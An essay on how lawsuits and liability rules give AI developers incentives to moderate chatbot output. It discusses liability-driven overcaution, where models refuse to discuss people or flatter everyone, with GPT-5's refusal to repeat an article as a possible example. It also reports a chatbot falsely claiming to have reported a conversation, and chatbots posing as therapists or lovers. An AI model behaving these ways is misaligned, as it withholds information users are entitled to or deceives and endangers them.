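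Courts make developers pay for far less than all the harm their models cause. Suppose a false news summary costs a million people $5 each. The total harm is $5 million, but nobody would sue over $5. Other victims can't prove that a chatbot caused their loss, or they sue a company that can't pay. If only one victim in ten wins, a court could restore the developer's incentive to moderate by awarding ten times the harm, but it would have to know how many victims never sued.

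People who used the chatbot themselves can at least produce the conversation. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. He still has to prove that the advice caused the delay, but he knows whom to sue and what the chatbot told him, whereas someone who receives a hateful leaflet may not know that a model wrote it.

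### Does Section 230 cover what a model writes?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a Facebook user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Facebook. No other user writes a chatbot's answer, so the protection may not apply to it.

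Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argue that a developer's protection from liability depends on how the system works. A system that only copies passages from websites resembles a search engine, and courts have protected the snippets in Google's search results. A model that writes new sentences will often have no protection, because no one else provided those sentences. A chatbot that searches the web and paraphrases what it finds falls in between, and its protection is weakest for a claim that none of its sources contains. Copying can still produce harmful advice, as when one system, asked what to do during a seizure, copied the part of a medical website that listed what not to do.

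Liability law could discourage moderation, because post-training on answers written by a company's own staff makes a model safer but also makes its output look more like the company's own speech. A developer that passes on other people's harmful text untouched might therefore keep its protection under Section 230, while one that tries to improve the text might lose it. This would work against one of Congress's aims for Section 230, which was to encourage filtering. Henderson and colleagues suggest relying on another part of the section, which protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith. They want courts to ensure that a good-faith effort to remove false statements never increases a developer's liability.

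Courts have so far mostly avoided deciding whether Section 230 protects chatbot developers. The first suits over chatbots concern bad design, carelessness or defamation, and judges have decided them without relying on Section 230, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). Rulings about social media point towards weaker protection. In Bouck, a court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content, Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) reports. That decision came at an early stage of the case and doesn't bind other courts.

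In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick objects in Techdirt's *Section 230* that the law was valuable mainly because it ended weak cases early. If he is right, developers will spend more on lawyers even when they have done nothing wrong. Careful and careless developers will both bear that cost, so it will do little to reward moderation.

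### False accusations

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation and reaches a third person. In the United States, a private individual must also show at least that the speaker should have known the statement was false. A public figure must show "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

Models fairly easily generate false and damaging statements about real people. An early version of ChatGPT produced the claim that Lemley had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, possibly because he writes about the subject. But a model has no state of mind, so a court has to consider what the company knew, and nobody at OpenAI knows what ChatGPT outputs about Lemley in a stranger's conversation. Henderson and colleagues think that knowing a model sometimes invents things probably isn't enough for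 actual malice, but that ignoring repeated reports of a particular falsehood might be. This gives a developer a strong reason to correct its model's outputs about people who complain, and a weaker reason to improve its outputs about everyone else.

The first major American ruling favored OpenAI. *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (Brown and Hummel, 2024) recounts that the radio host Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT suggested to a user that he was embezzling from a gun rights group. A Georgia judge let the case continue in January 2024, but OpenAI won in May 2025 without a trial. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court ruled for OpenAI in part because ChatGPT's warnings meant that no reasonable person could have taken the answer as fact, and because OpenAI's extensive work to reduce hallucinations showed that it had been neither negligent nor malicious.

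The second reason gives developers an incentive to spend money on accuracy. But if the first reason is enough to win a case, a line of small print that costs almost nothing will do, and the spending on accuracy is legally unnecessary. Henderson and colleagues had expected warnings to fail in most cases, because many users ignore them and OpenAI's own app store listing promised "Instant Answers". Warnings should also become less convincing as models improve, since people who rarely see a mistake have little reason to expect one.

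Google has had less success against the activist Robby Starbuck, who alleges that its chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, falsely described him as a child rapist and linked him to a white supremacist. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that on 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss his case. She has not found that Google did anything wrong. Starbuck also sued Meta over a false statement by its chatbot, but he dropped that case.

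Starbuck claims that Google deliberately biased its chatbot against him, and his source is the chatbot itself. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines this as a new way to prove actual malice. The judge called the theory sensational but would not reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. A chatbot's statements about itself seem a poor basis for a verdict, because it can hallucinate those too. ChatGPT, for example, falsely told Allan Brooks that it had reported his conversation to OpenAI.

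German law may give victims a faster remedy. A Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google after its AI Overviews falsely tied two publishers to scams. Techdirt's *Liability* reports that the court treated the overviews as Google's own content, unlike a list of search results, and that Google had not responded properly to the publishers' earlier demand. The injunction requires Google to stop repeating those particular claims, which probably costs far less than making the overviews reliable.

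### Chatbots as products

The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. American courts have rarely applied this rule to information, and Henderson and colleagues name aeronautical charts as the exception. In one case, a court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable for wrongly showing a deadly mushroom as edible.

Megan Garcia's suit tests whether courts will treat a chatbot more like a machine or a book. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life in February 2024 after long involvement with chatbots on Character.AI, a companion service. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025) reports her allegation that the company programmed its chatbots to pose as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. She also sued Google, arguing that it helped create the technology.

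The companies argued that the chatbots' output was protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (quoted in Futurism). She dismissed some claims but let others proceed, holding that the companies plausibly had a duty to guard against foreseeable risks. A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she did not find that the chatbot caused the boy's death. She also refused the companies an early appeal, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

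Suits about design can do more for moderation than suits about single statements. A company may be able to avoid another suit like Walters's just by stopping its model from discussing Mark Walters, whereas avoiding another like Garcia's requires changing how its chatbots treat lonely teenagers in general. The European Union has gone further than American courts. Its revised directive explicitly classifies software and AI systems as products, so a victim need not prove that the producer was negligent.

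### Hate speech and bias

Most hateful outputs give nobody grounds to sue. In the US, the First Amendment protects much hate speech, and defamation law protects the reputations of identifiable people. Grok's claim that people with surnames like Steinberg keep turning up in extreme activism accused thousands of people at once, so none of them would have an easy defamation case. If Grok had invented a criminal conviction for a particular David Steinberg, he might have one. A developer that thinks only about lawsuits will therefore work harder to prevent false accusations against individuals than to prevent racial abuse, even if the abuse hurts more people.

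When hate speech leads to violence, American courts usually require proof that the company meant to help with a crime before they hold it liable. Henderson and colleagues think this rules out all but the most extreme AI cases. A plaintiff who claims only that the developer was careless must also show that it could have foreseen the harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers a woman's allegation that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

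Bias is more likely to create a legal claim when it affects a decision such as hiring, because rejecting applicants for their race is illegal and writing a slanted essay about taxes is not. The law firm Quinn Emanuel cites a California appeals court ruling that allowed a discrimination suit over how Facebook's software chose who saw adverts. But few job applicants would find out that a model had discriminated against them, and the employer who used the model is easier to sue than the company that trained it.

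### Should the developer pay, or the professional?

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, ask who should pay when a professional relies on a false AI answer and someone else is harmed. In their model, a professional, such as a lawyer, chooses between settling a case, which is safe, and going to trial, which earns her more but may harm her client. She can first consult an AI system, whose advice is right if it has sound information and no better than a coin toss if it hallucinates. She can pay to check favourable advice, which exposes some hallucinations. The developer can pay to make hallucinations rarer, but the lawyer can't see whether it has done so.

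If a lawyer who uses an AI system is liable for its errors, she checks its output whenever checking is worthwhile, but the developer spends nothing on accuracy. She would pay more for a more accurate system, but she can't tell whether a system is more accurate, so the developer gains nothing by improving it. If the developer is liable, it improves the system to reduce the compensation it owes. The lawyer may then stop checking, because the developer will pay for her mistakes.

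The table applies their formulas to the numbers in their example, read as thousands of dollars. A trial earns the lawyer $4,000. It has a 30% chance of going badly, which costs the client $20,000 and does $4,000 of damage to her reputation. A check costs $200 and catches 80% of hallucinations. The joint gain is what the lawyer and developer have left after subtracting all costs, including harm to the client.

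| Hallucination rate at first | Who is liable | Rate after any investment | Does the lawyer check? | Chance of harm | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Lawyer | 50% | Yes | 1.5% | $1,120 |
| 50% | Developer | 37% | No | 5.5% | $987 |
| 30% | Lawyer | 30% | Yes | 0.9% | $1,736 |
| 30% | Developer | 20% | No | 2.9% | $1,781 |
| 10% | Lawyer | 10% | No | 1.5% | $2,360 |
| 10% | Developer | 2% | No | 0.3% | $2,601 |

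When the system is unreliable, making the lawyer liable is better because her checks prevent most of the harm. Once the initial hallucination rate falls below about 35%, making the developer liable is better. At 30%, developer liability still leads to more harm than lawyer liability, but the lawyer saves the cost of checking and wins some good cases she would otherwise have settled. At 10%, she wouldn't check under either rule, so only the developer's investment matters. The better rule may therefore have changed between 2023 and 2026 as models became more reliable.

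In Tsoy's model, by contrast, moving existing liability from deployers to the developer changes nobody's safety spending. The main reason is probably that deployers can see how safe a model is before they agree on a price. De Chiara and colleagues also find that if everyone could see the system's accuracy, making the professional liable would lead to both the right investment and the right amount of checking. Publishing hallucination rates could therefore provide some of the same incentive as a lawsuit, though a lawyer can't tell from a score on general questions how often a model will be wrong about her own cases.

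Another possible rule makes the developer liable only if the professional checked the output. This encourages checking, sometimes too much of it, but the professional has to be able to prove that she checked. And if a system is so good that nobody checks, the developer escapes liability and stops investing in moderation.

A developer can also accept liability voluntarily. Microsoft has promised to defend paying customers if copyright holders sue them over its AI's output, and De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise commits the company to preventing infringement. Customers would learn more from a similar promise about hallucinations than from a warning.

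The model applies much better to doctors, lawyers and engineers using AI than to hate speech. It assumes that the user is a professional who wants a correct answer and can check it, but someone who asks a chatbot for racist jokes has no interest in checking them. It also assumes that victims always receive full compensation.

### The states' lawsuits

State governments can sue over harm that is too small or too widespread for individuals to pursue. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate but coordinated suits. The eight states use the same lawyers, and many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta, which settled in August (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

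The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted with suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages. The company also faces private suits, including one over a man who killed his mother and then himself. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), in April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause that case, mainly because a related state case would not settle all of it. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

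Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the former xAI companies on 23 November 2026 over Grok's sexualised images. The states argue that the companies disregarded safety while building and releasing Grok (OPB, *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers*, 2026). *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the legal claims. Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them, and concealed risks. Oregon also alleges that the companies gave misleading assurances, and that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice.

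If the offence is a misleading promise, a company can avoid it by improving its safeguards or by promising less, and promising less is cheaper. Oregon's additional claim would penalise a company for lacking safeguards, whatever it had promised.

Both states seek penalties and want the companies to hand over any gains from the violations. The table compares the maximum penalties with the fines under a Minnesota law that has banned such "nudify" tools since August. xAI tried and failed to block that law, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). The table also shows how many violations would add up to $50 million, roughly the cost of 50 very well-paid safety staff for a year.

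| State | Maximum for one violation | Violations that add up to $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $2,500 | 20,000 |
| Oregon | $25,000 | 2,000 |
| Minnesota | $500,000 | 100 |

The total penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation. *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026) reports that Virginia accuses the companies of misleading millions of its residents. The maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion if the court counted a million people as separate violations, but $25,000 if it counted ten misleading statements. Oregon has asked its court to count each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic separately. Until a court decides, the companies can't work out how much moderation would pay for itself.

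These are consumer protection suits, so the penalties would go to the states and not to the women in the pictures. Some of those women have brought their own case. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California refused to delay it or move it to Texas. If the judge lets them sue as a group, the case could include thousands of women who would never have sued alone, which would expose the company to liability for much more of the harm.

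### When a company cannot pay

Character.AI, once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, while facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users. In December it announced a bid of just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, since other companion apps and general chatbots were competing for the same users. A family that wins a large award against a bankrupt company may collect only a small part of it.

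A company that expects to be unable to pay for all the harm it causes has less reason to be careful. Suppose a company worth $32 million has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the company's expected payment is at most $320,000, about 3% of that harm. OpenAI or Google could pay the full $1 billion, so their expected payment would be $10 million. Liability therefore gives small companion apps the least incentive to moderate, and they also tend to lose the most customers when they do. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that companies that can't pay may need to be regulated before they cause harm.

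Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer with money at stake might insist on proper filters, but insurers seem to be moving away from covering harm caused by AI. In July 2026 Claims Journal reported growing interest in AI exclusions, clauses that release an insurer from paying for such harm. An exclusion could strengthen a rich developer's incentive to moderate, since the developer would pay the damages itself. It makes little difference to the incentive of a company with few assets, and that company's victims lose the one party that could have paid them. A small clinic without cover might refuse to use a chatbot, or insist that the developer promise to pay for the chatbot's mistakes.

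### What companies do after being sued

There is little evidence that lawsuits alone have made developers moderate more. OpenAI's 2025 protections for people in distress followed bad publicity as well as lawsuits. X made its main changes to Grok in January, while regulators in several countries were pressing it.

That month, 35 state attorneys general told xAI in a letter to devote "sufficient attention and resources" to preventing harm, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. They also asked it to remove existing images and to let X users decide whether Grok could edit their pictures. These demands addressed spending on moderation much more directly than a court award would. xAI also sued a user while facing suits over the same problem, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) points out. Suing a user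 might deter some misuse, but it does not improve the filter.

Protections can also create new legal risks. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins by disputing OpenAI's page about parental controls. A developer that describes its safeguards in detail gives a state more statements to call misleading, so its lawyers may prefer vague descriptions. The lawyers may also discourage research, because a study like OpenAI's of its heaviest users could help a plaintiff show that the company knew of a danger. A company that never ran such a study could more easily plead ignorance, though courts can limit this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

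Henderson and colleagues warn that liability may encourage developers to use easier substitutes for accuracy. Checking whether a statement about someone is true is much harder than checking whether it is flattering, which classifiers could already do with over 97% accuracy in 2023. A developer afraid of defamation suits could train its model to be positive about everyone or to avoid discussing people at all. Such a model would also fail to tell a parent who asked about a sex offender that he had real convictions.

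GPT-5's refusal to repeat the article on the "Weinstein effect" may be an example of liability leading to more moderation. One refusal doesn't prove that fear of lawsuits shaped the model's training, but developers clearly have an incentive to prefer refusals, since a man whom a chatbot falsely accuses can sue, while a parent whom it refuses to warn almost certainly can't. Researchers could test for this effect by asking chatbots about well-documented crimes committed by people who have sued a developer and by similar people who haven't. If the chatbots refused more often for the first group, the lawsuits would have made them avoid discussing particular people rather than made them more accurate.
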